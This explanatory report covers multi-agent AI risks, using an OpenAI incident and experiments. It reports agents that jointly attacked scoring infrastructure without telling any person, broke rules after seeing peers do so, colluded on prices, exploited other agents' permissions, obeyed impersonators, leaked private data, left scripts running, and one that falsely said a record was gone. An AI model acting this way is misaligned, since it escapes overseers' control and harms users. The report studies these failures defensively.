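By this count, a shared goal explains far more of the growth than orders or loyalty do. However, the investigators did not check the labels in detail, and an agent can follow its peers without mentioning them. The two accounts also differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to understand the scorer. The AI tool classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding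 solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, but the investigators found the two motives hard to separate.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. The group could also restrain its members. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first appears to have dropped the idea.

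No agent told a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that there was no user to tell, and others raised their concerns on the board instead. An agent with an impossible task and nobody to report it to had good reason to ask other agents for help.

### How far the incident applies elsewhere

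OpenAI ran these tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. In its own preliminary tests afterwards, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

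Most agents never joined the group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the board made up only 6% even if the total was as low as 20,000. The figure of over 90% for the attack covers only agents already using the board, so it doesn't show how an average agent would behave.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not study the earlier message boards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They report that these agents were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The message counts are therefore better evidence than the descriptions of motives, and the group may have been less organised than it appears.

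Agents could also find one another this way on tasks unrelated to hacking, because any company can give an agent a job that depends on a missing file. Before the note about the protein file, an agent with a spreadsheet task had tried to get around a blocked link and accidentally left a file in the store.

### When agents see others break a rule

The incident cannot show how much the example of other agents mattered, because impossible tasks and long running times were also pushing the agents towards the same behaviour. Experiments can vary what an agent sees its peers do and keep everything else fixed. Several have used ordinary business tasks, such as writing a finance report, repairing a pricing service or handling confidential office documents. All were simulations, so they don't measure how often agents break rules in real companies.

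Check Point, a security company, published one of these experiments in October 2026. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes how an agent on a finance team needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could obey by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read messages from ten scripted teammates. The researchers adjusted the task so that the agent would start out breaking the rule roughly half the time, though this starting rate differed a little between series.

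| What the teammates did | Agent broke the rule | Rate in the same series without it |
|---|---|---|
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Four agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 74% | 44% |
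| Eight agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 98% | 44% |

The agent became more careful when teammates argued for opening the folder. It broke the rule more often when teammates who had promised to obey reported that they had opened the folder, even though they gave no reasons and did not ask it to do the same. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, while open encouragement is easy to recognise as pressure.

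The agent's own explanations offer some support for this. In over 400 violations, it never mentioned its teammates, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason. When it did give one, it cited an unverified message claiming the restriction had been lifted. An agent that sees eight teammates open the folder has more reason to believe such a message. It may be treating the behaviour of others as evidence, as with factual questions, but here a mistake leads it to break a rule.

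Only one agent in the experiment was real, so the result does not directly show what a whole group would do, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose eleven agents all respond like the one Check Point tested, and each can see the other ten. If 44% break the rule at first, each agent sees about 4.4 others do so. Interpolating linearly between the measured points, we can estimate that this would raise the rate to about 76%. Each agent would then see about 7.6 violations, which would raise the rate to about 96%. Nearly the whole group would therefore break the rule within a few rounds. This estimate is for a rule that agents often break even when alone. If they almost never broke a rule alone, violations of it might not spread at all.

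Check Point reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. Check Point sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the problem. @IT's Japanese report *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* cautions that the 98% violation rate comes from a single model in one controlled scenario.

Rule-breaking spread less strongly in larger groups of live agents. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, which used six models and programming exercises with a faulty automated test. Agents had instructions not to get round the test and could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut that the grading system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work. In networks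 of 256 agents, the share that broke the rule rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds. Agents that obeyed the rule posted warnings, which limited the spread.

In a separate experiment, a reviewing agent rejected almost every shortcut, but 59 of 172 workers (34%) still broke the rule. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the preprint's experiments, so they show much more about how rule-breaking spreads than about how often it begins.

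Open pressure can also work on agents, despite Check Point's result. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports a test by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service and protect a secret token, a kind of password. On a forum, 24 other agents had the solution, but they demanded the token and asked each newcomer to run an unknown script. In 181 trials, agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24%. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%.

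The difference may come from what the group offered. Check Point's teammates mostly argued, whereas AE Studio's forum had the answer and required something in return. The models also differed. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for many of the leaks. Check Point's experiment therefore doesn't show that a company's own agents will resist persuasion.

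Peers are also only one of several influences on an agent in an office. The Korean report *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026) covers a study in which researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere gave six models a total of 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. The three adverse conditions were a fellow agent that advised skipping a safety step, a memory of earlier exceptions, and a superior's order to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these conditions, 60.1% when two were combined, and 50.3% with all three, so the effects do not simply add up. These figures don't separate the effect of the fellow agent's advice from that of the other two conditions.

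### When agents with separate goals form alliances

The OpenAI agents shared a goal, but agents with competing goals can also start to cooperate. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 15 kinds of group failure in simulations. In one simulation, three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. Each agent names a price in each of ten rounds, and the lowest price wins the sale. The sellers can message one another, but their instructions do not mention cooperation. Competition should push the price down to about 10.

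Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. Four of 15 runs met this definition: one of five with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and three of five when they added a patient personality. The runs are too few to show that the personality mattered. If it had no effect, the three collusive runs in the last two groups would still all fall in the same group one time in six.

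The test for collusion is also looser than Huang and colleagues' definition, which requires the other sellers to respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable. A rising price alone doesn't show such a response. The runs do show that agents can end up charging high prices without being told to.

A second simulation more closely resembles work inside one organisation. Three agents, A, B and C, each need the same processor for a two-stage job. The first stage takes six hours and the second takes four. The processor costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that, a price at which no agent can afford to finish. The agents wait in a queue, and an agent that has just completed a stage can move one other agent to the front. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own profit.

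In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, and it never chose B. It sometimes described choosing C as making an ally, and C often returned the favour. When the power was free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours, so B could not finish. An $80 fee weakened the alliance. The results look different when one counts finished jobs. The first row of the table follows from the published rules, and the other two show the typical order of work that Huang and colleagues report.

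| Use of the queue | Order in the cheap period | Cheap hours used | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves anyone forward | A, B, C | 18 | 0 |
| Moving an agent is free | A, C, A, C | 20 | 2 |
| Moving an agent costs $80 | A, C, A | 16 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues count the alliance as a failure because it shut B out. A company that owned all three agents would probably prefer two finished jobs to none, unless B's job was the most important. The fee weakened the alliance and made the result worse. An unplanned alliance is therefore not always bad for the owner, but A and C formed theirs for their own benefit, without considering which jobs the owner needed.

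Agents can also leave necessary work undone when each chooses its own tasks. In another simulation, agents chose among required tasks, some of which offered less reward for the effort than others. In nine of 18 trials, they had not covered every task after five rounds. Huang and colleagues report that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to stop harmful strategies that the environment still rewarded. A company can change the reward instead. For the processor, it could rank the three jobs itself and reserve the cheap hours for the two that matter most.

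## Permissions and private data when agents act for several people

Software enforces each agent's permissions separately, but agents can ask one another for help. A coding agent that cannot open the customer database may still get data from it by asking an agent that can. Each agent then stays within its own permissions, but nobody with the right authority has approved the transfer.

### How one agent uses another's permission

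Suppose a coding agent at the hypothetical software company is fixing a fault in the billing program. It needs real bookings to reproduce the fault, but the company does not let coding agents read the live customer database. It does let them file help-desk tickets so they can report broken tools. The agent files a ticket asking for the billing team's test account to be given access to the database, and says the fix is urgent. The help-desk agent handles requests like this all day and the reason is sensible, so it grants access. The coding agent then logs in with the test account and copies 10,000 guest records into a test file.

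The software checked a permission at every step. The coding agent had permission to file tickets, the help-desk agent to grant access, and by the end the test account to read the database. But the software never checked whether the engineer who started the coding agent had the authority to approve the access. Security engineers call an agent like the help-desk agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

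The problem is older than language models, and Reid and colleagues point out that it can defeat many kinds of process. They think agents are especially prone to it because vendors generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. In one variant, an agent doesn't need to persuade a second agent. If it can start sub-agents and choose their permissions, it can give a sub-agent access it lacks itself.

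An agent can therefore indirectly use the permissions of every agent that will do what it asks. If the help-desk agent can ask a finance agent for refunds, the coding agent can get a refund by asking the help-desk agent to request one. A company that reviews each agent's permissions separately will miss this indirect access.

### Narrower authority and later checks

One remedy is to pass on less authority with each request. The software attaches a list of permissions to a task, and each agent that handles the task can shorten the list but not extend it. If E, C and H are the permissions of the engineer, the coding agent and the help-desk agent, the task can use only

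E ∩ C ∩ H

which means the permissions that appear on all three lists. The customer database is not on the coding agent's list, so the ticket cannot lead to access however well the agent words it. The same rule stops an agent from giving a sub-agent more access than it has.

Applied strictly, though, this rule would stop a help desk from doing its job. A new employee asks for access to the staff calendar because she cannot grant it to herself. The company therefore needs a second list of what each person or agent may ask for and who has to approve it. For the customer database, the approver could be the manager responsible for guest data, who would record the approval in a system that agents cannot edit. The help-desk agent would still interpret the ticket, but a program would check whether the approval exists.

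Reid and colleagues also recommend checking authority at each sensitive action instead of once at the start. Suppose a contractor sets an agent to export a large file at nine in the morning, and the contract ends at noon. With a single check at the start, the export could run all evening. Checking again before each batch would stop it soon after noon. Neither approach would prevent an authorised engineer's agent from copying guest records to the wrong place, because both confirm only that the engineer has permission.

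Established identity-management practice is to limit each account to what its job requires and to withdraw access when someone leaves. Delegating only part of one's authority is also an old idea. Agents create a newer difficulty because they rewrite requests as they pass them on. The software has to keep a task's permissions attached to it even as the wording changes.

### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

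*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, email account and memory, and an owner who had set it up. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

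The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. They listed and moved files and ran commands for people with no connection to the owner. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. Another refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it handed it over with the number, bank details and medical information included.

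Impersonating an agent's owner worked in some channels but not in others. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already dealt with him, the agent detected that the account's ID number was wrong and refused to help. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of that exchange and treated the researcher as the owner. It then deleted its own memory and instruction files and accepted a new administrator.

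In another test, two agents received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. The agents rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by messaging the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts reported stolen. A check on authority is unreliable if its source may be compromised, so the software company should use a program that checks authority directly with the login system.

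Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without trying to estimate how often they occur, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause one, so their cases show only that such failures can happen. The agents also lacked basic protections that a company could add, such as limits on which commands they can run. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner without success before one of them found a way.

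The agents did resist some requests. One refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had the technical access. Another warned a fellow agent that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

The help-desk agent would face a harder version of this problem because it serves people who aren't its owner. Ranking those people by seniority doesn't fully solve it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on instructions from several users at once, with each user's level of authority included. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when the users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. The paper advises against using seniority alone in real systems and suggests explicit rules based on ownership, delegation and consent. Under such rules, the manager responsible for guest data could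 refuse a director's request for it.

### Sub-agents that keep running

Suppose an orchestrator starts six coding agents to change the date format in every hotel's records. An engineer notices that the new format is wrong and stops the orchestrator. The six agents still have their tasks and permissions, so they keep damaging records. Security teams sometimes call such agents orphans because the agent that supervised them is no longer running.

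Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown that reaches every sub-agent, including any that other sub-agents have started. As a backup, they suggest time limits on each agent and a cap on how many can run at once. A time limit reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Under an eight-hour limit, a worker could keep changing records for hours after the engineer found the mistake, while a ten-minute limit would cut off legitimate jobs that need longer.

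A shutdown that reaches only agents can also miss the scripts and scheduled jobs they create. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, two agents instructed to answer each other's messages continued for at least nine days, and one created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. A signal sent only to sub-agents would have left the scripts and the scheduled job running.

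The company would do better running each job in a container, a closed-off part of a computer that an administrator can shut down along with everything inside it. It should also cancel the job's login credentials, in case the agents have started something on another machine. Both are standard tools, and operating systems have long been able to stop a program together with the programs it started. The new difficulty is that an agent may decide to start other agents halfway through a job, so nobody can list them in advance.

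A sudden stop may also leave half the hotels with the old date format and half with the new one. The workers could instead check whether their job is still active before changing each record. They would then stop between records, and the log would show which records to restore.

### Actions that nobody answers for

Suppose all the company's agents log in to the customer database through one account, and that account deletes a hotel's bookings. Even if the engineers can work out which agent did it, they may not be able to tell whose instructions it was following, because the record doesn't show the agent's principal, meaning the person or body it acts for.

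Giving each agent its own account doesn't always solve this. The help-desk agent may still serve 800 people through its one account, so the company also has to record who made each request. Reid and colleagues add that an agent's identity may not be traceable to any responsible person, for example because the employee who set it up has left. They recommend giving every instance a permanent ID with a named owner and managing agents through the same system as staff accounts. Agents also should not use an employee's login, because their actions would then be recorded as the employee's.

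This is the most established remedy in the section, and according to Reid and colleagues, mature standards already provide the necessary technology. But even a complete record may not settle who is responsible. If an engineer tells an agent to clear out old test data and it deletes real bookings, the deletion will be recorded under the engineer's name, even though the engineer never asked for it. If the head of IT is the named owner of 800 productivity agents, she can answer for how they are set up but cannot know what each of them did. The company has to decide in advance who answers for which kinds of mistake.

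### When one agent knows several people's secrets

Permissions control what an agent can read, but not whom it tells. Suppose an employee, Priya, asks the help-desk agent to redirect her email in March because she is having surgery. An hour later, a colleague asks the agent why Priya's project has a new manager, and it tells him about the surgery. The agent had good reason to know about the surgery and its answer was helpful, but it told the wrong person. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage, because information the agent holds for one person reaches another.

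Privacy researchers describe the mistake using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether information should be shared depends on whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people shared it. It is appropriate to mention Priya's surgery to the help desk but not to her colleague, so the agent could not decide what to do from a label such as "confidential" alone.

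The format of a conversation makes this harder. Vendors' chat systems usually label text as coming from "the user" and have no separate label for a second person. Yang and colleagues explain that when several people share an agent, the software puts all their messages under that one label and writes each person's name beside their words. The model then has to rely on names in the text to track who said what.

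### How often models reveal private information

The best-known figure comes from Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*. They used GPT-4 to write 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discussed a secret about a fourth, such as a surprise party, and also mentioned something everyone needed to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person and a fifth then joined. The models being tested were told to summarise the meeting for all five people and to protect privacy.

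GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40%, which is true only of GPT-4. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret in just 9% of summaries but left out the shared information in 64%. The leakage rates may be too low, because Mireshghallah and colleagues counted only summaries that repeated the secret's exact wording.

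Leaks were much more common over repeated attempts. In ten attempts at each of the 20 transcripts, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once for 16 of them. Telling the models to think step by step did not help, as the rates rose slightly to 40% and 61%. In a related test, ChatGPT often mentioned the need for privacy in its reasoning just before it revealed the secret.

These models are all old now, but Yang and colleagues found similar problems in current ones. In their access-control test, an agent guarded information such as a salary database while several simulated users asked for it, some falsely claiming authority. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 26 models.

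| Model | Protecting restricted information | Serving authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret but often failed people who were entitled to an answer. A company that looked only at the first column would choose it and miss this problem. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so a model can protect private data and still answer people who are entitled to it.

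Long conversations made leaks more likely. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for protecting information in the first round but 91.1 by the tenth. Having more opportunities to leak probably does not fully explain the drop. If the model had a constant 0.3% chance of leaking in each round, and a single leak counted as failure from then on, it would still protect the information 97.0% of the time after ten rounds. A company should therefore test its agents in conversations as long as those they will have in use.

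The people and records in this test were artificial, and another language model played the users. Human raters found most of a sample of 60 cases plausible, but their ratings are weak evidence of how often real employees would ask for one another's data.

Two other studies count any disclosure that doesn't suit the context, so their figures don't measure how often agents mix up two employees' data. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer, and 12 of them leaked information in more than half of their scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in only 13.7% and rarely refused a task. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw. With repeated runs, these figures rose to 46.0% and 58.0%. The two studies' tests differ too much to show that the newer model is worse, but the gap between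 Claude Code and OpenClaw shows that the software around a model can substantially affect how often it leaks information.

It is harder to say how much leakage comes from agents talking to one another. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that earlier tests of multi-agent systems found new routes for leaks but did not separate the effects of dialogue, model capability and each agent's role. A company can't tell from those tests whether a more capable model or fewer conversations between agents would reduce leaks more.

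### Separate contexts and placeholders

The simplest remedy is to give each person and task a separate context. If the help-desk agent starts afresh with every ticket, its context won't include Priya's surgery when her colleague writes. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes building this separation into the software around a shared agent, with a private context and explicit permissions for each user. Keeping customers' data apart is established practice, but doing so inside an agent's working memory is new.

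The separation has to cover everything the agent can read. If the agent saves notes on Priya's ticket to a shared memory and reads them before answering her colleague, the fresh context does not keep her information separate. Information can also stay in the context after the agent deletes it from memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted researchers' names from its memory files and told one of them that the record was gone, although the names were still in its current context.

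Separate contexts can also weaken security. The impersonator in *Agents of Chaos* succeeded in the new channel because the agent did not carry over its suspicion from the old one. The software company could keep verified identities and security warnings in a separate record and load that record into every context, without including the contents of anyone's ticket.

Some jobs need information from several people. To arrange a meeting, for example, an agent has to combine their calendars. Reid and colleagues note that agents often reveal private matters while being useful, such as by explaining why someone is busy. But withholding information can make the agent less likely to succeed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 arranged a valid meeting 85.2% of the time when participants disclosed their full availability and 75.0% of the time when they disclosed only part of it.

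For data such as salaries, the company can use placeholders. An agent drafts a letter that says "your new salary is [salary]", and a separate program fills in the number after checking that the recipient may see it. The agent never sees the real figure, so it can't reveal it, but it also can't notice if somebody has typed $6,000 instead of $60,000. Placeholders work for facts stored in a known field, but the reason for Priya's absence might appear anywhere in an email.

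In a related method, the agent writes a short program to process the data without reading it. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from reaching anyone who lacks permission to see it. This works well if the agent can plan the whole job in advance, as with a monthly payroll report, but not if it has to read each message to decide what to do next. Both methods come from recent research on protecting agents from malicious instructions, and neither is standard practice yet.

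A filter on outgoing messages can catch some of what remains. It can recognise a bank account number by its format, but it would be less reliable at flagging "she'll be recovering until April" as private. The company can avoid that problem by collecting less. The help-desk agent needs only two dates to redirect Priya's email, so the form should not ask her for a reason.

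## Why testing the system before use leaves much unknown

Because the software company controls all its agents, it can test them together in a sandbox. It could copy its codebase and staff handbook, fill a customer database with invented guests, and run the help-desk agent and the six coding agents there for a week. It might well discover that a coding agent can persuade the help-desk agent to grant access to the database. If the week passes without trouble, the company still knows little about how often the system will fail.

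### Why the agents need testing together

Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail as a group. Reid and colleagues call this the agent-system evaluation gap. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that this can happen even if the individual tests are perfect. Its argument uses numbered agents of two kinds, A and B. Each agent is safe on every possible input when it runs alone, but an A and a B with matching numbers run a dangerous program together.

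Suppose a company keeps a list of approved agents and lets any two of them work together. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 is unsafe with B1. If the list includes all four agents so that both safe pairs can work together, it also allows the unsafe pair. The company has to approve combinations of agents instead, or give up some safe combinations.

The proof shows only that such agents are possible. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap in more ordinary work. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals, such as one for raising a regional bank's profits, in situations based on US enforcement actions. The other two were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and another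 to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In a blind rating of 74 proposals, people gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents' work 0.72. In the transcripts, agents with a narrow part of the job, such as financial projections, did not consider how the whole proposal would affect people, and other agents sometimes stopped emailing those that objected, which may explain the teams' lower ethics scores.

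The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, teams did almost as well as single agents on two kinds of task. On news recommendations, both improved a good deal and by the same amount, so teams stayed just as far behind. A company that tested only a single agent would have seen this improvement without learning that teams still did worse.

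Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All of these models date from 2025. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that operate a computer, with attacks succeeding more often against models inside multi-agent frameworks than against the same models working alone.

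### How many runs would be enough

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent can be in five states, such as idle, waiting for an answer or halfway through an edit, the ten together can be in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of states. Testing each combination for one minute would take more than 18 years. Counting its productivity agents, the software company has 807 agents, which form 325,221 pairs.

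Testers can cover every combination of states for every pair among ten agents in a few dozen well-chosen runs, because each run tests 45 pairs at once. Software engineers have long used this shortcut, but it can miss a failure that needs three agents in particular states, and it works only if somebody can list the states that matter. Theory offers little help with larger systems. For agents with fixed limits, *Pandora's Toolbox* gives a number of steps after which a system that has not yet called a dangerous program never will. That number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

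Language models can also respond differently to the same input, so a clean run doesn't guarantee that the next one will be clean. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^N

If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is about 5% when p = 3/N. After N clean runs, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. With 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.1%, or ten failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the company would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a day.

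Even this limit is optimistic if the runs resemble one another. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for office agents, has 328 cases based on 76 tasks, and its uncertainty estimates treat only the tasks as independent. If the software company reaches 3,000 runs by replaying 60 tickets 50 times each, it learns a lot about those tickets but may have as few as 60 independent observations. In that case, the limit on the failure rate for new tickets is 5%.

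The company also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If its checks catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and the true rate could be 0.2% even after 3,000 apparently clean runs.

Rare failures are the hardest to find by testing before use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). It suggests testing more often in conditions that make failure likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

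For example, suppose that agents corrupt booking records only when the database is slow, and that it is slow for 1% of tasks. The company could slow the database down in all 3,000 runs. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% of tasks run on a slow database, or 0.001% of all tasks. That is at most one failure every ten days, instead of ten a day. But the calculation covers only failures with this cause, and somebody has to suspect the cause before the company can test for it.

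### Failures that need time, and systems that change

Some failures take many rounds to develop. The retailer's pricing agent made its cuts four weeks apart, so a one-week test would have ended before the first cut. A sandbox can make simulated time pass faster, but the agents still have to make every decision, and the company pays for each call to the model. A test of 50 simulated months may therefore cost as much as thousands of short runs while giving only 50 observations.

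Agents also change during use. They add to their memories, adapt to one another and create links that were not in the test, such as the shared document that connected a productivity agent to a coding agent. Reid and colleagues point out that these changes make it hard even to define the system under test.

Changes that people make can invalidate a test more suddenly. Reid and colleagues (2025) say that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent. They suggest rewording the prompts during testing, without changing their meaning, to see whether the group behaves differently. *AgentS4D* tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. Moving the model with the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour to another harness changed that rate. The company should therefore test again if it switches to a new coding tool, even if it keeps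 the same model.

A vendor's update may make months of test results unreliable. A model's behaviour can also change between updates. In ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues analysed at OpenAI, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation.

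### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox leaves out some of the people, data and systems that agents will encounter in use, and these may cause the failure. Testers often use language models to play the missing people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using a test of retail support agents. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

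*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators generally made the job too easy. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. Together, the two studies suggest that a company cannot correct for simulated staff just by subtracting a few points from the score.

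Simulation can still help a company choose between versions of an agent. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-support agents at Nubank, a bank, on simulated customers before trying them on real ones. Four versions of one agent ranked similarly in simulated and real conversations, although four is a very small sample for measuring a correlation. The team then screened 29 configurations of a successor in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the chosen configuration raised the share of cases that customers completed without asking for human support by 8.82 percentage points.

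Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, but the live trial supports their method for choosing agents. The research provides less evidence about safety. The simulator intercepted every request to the bank's systems and made up a reply, so the test could not reveal a fault in those systems or in how the agent affected them.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict the failure rates of new models before release. They had each model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the actual ones for three models. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five, and the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

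That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and even a rough forecast will put them in the right order. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better when rates had changed substantially. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

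Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This should encourage a company with full control, since it can copy its own systems more accurately than an outsider could.

A realistic environment also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for simulated deployment was much closer to 5.4%. The software company should therefore use old tickets, with private details removed, instead of writing neat new ones.

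Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because each action can change files or databases that later actions depend on. To simulate OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' replies. At first, a detector comparing real and simulated versions picked the wrong one as real only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, examples of past replies and read-only access to some services, which raised the detector's error rate to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. But the method replaces one reply or step at a time, so it cannot show how a group of agents would develop over days.

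The alternative is to connect the test to live systems. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that tests software changes this way and warns that realistic traffic also carries the test's effects beyond the software being tested. The platform isolates some of the connected systems, monitors others and limits which machines the test traffic can reach. The risk is greater with agents because they look for new routes. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company from inside a test that was supposed to be isolated.

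### Whether a test measures the right thing

Reid and colleagues organise their 2025 advice around validity, the degree to which a test measures what people think it measures. They distinguish five types.

| Type of validity | Question | How a help-desk test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Every ticket comes from permanent staff and none from contractors |
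| Criterion | Do the scores predict a known outcome? | Agents with high scores cause as many complaints as the others |
| Construct | Does the measure capture the intended quality? | The score counts closed tickets, so an agent can raise it by granting every request |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Simulated staff explain their problems clearly and real staff do not |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The company stops checking access requests after a clean test |

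No single method satisfies all five, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining several. Testers can use simulation to see how agents behave over many rounds, and observational data, such as messages, actions and files, to trace how a result came about. They can also stop an agent partway through and ask what it thinks the others are doing, though its answer may be wrong.

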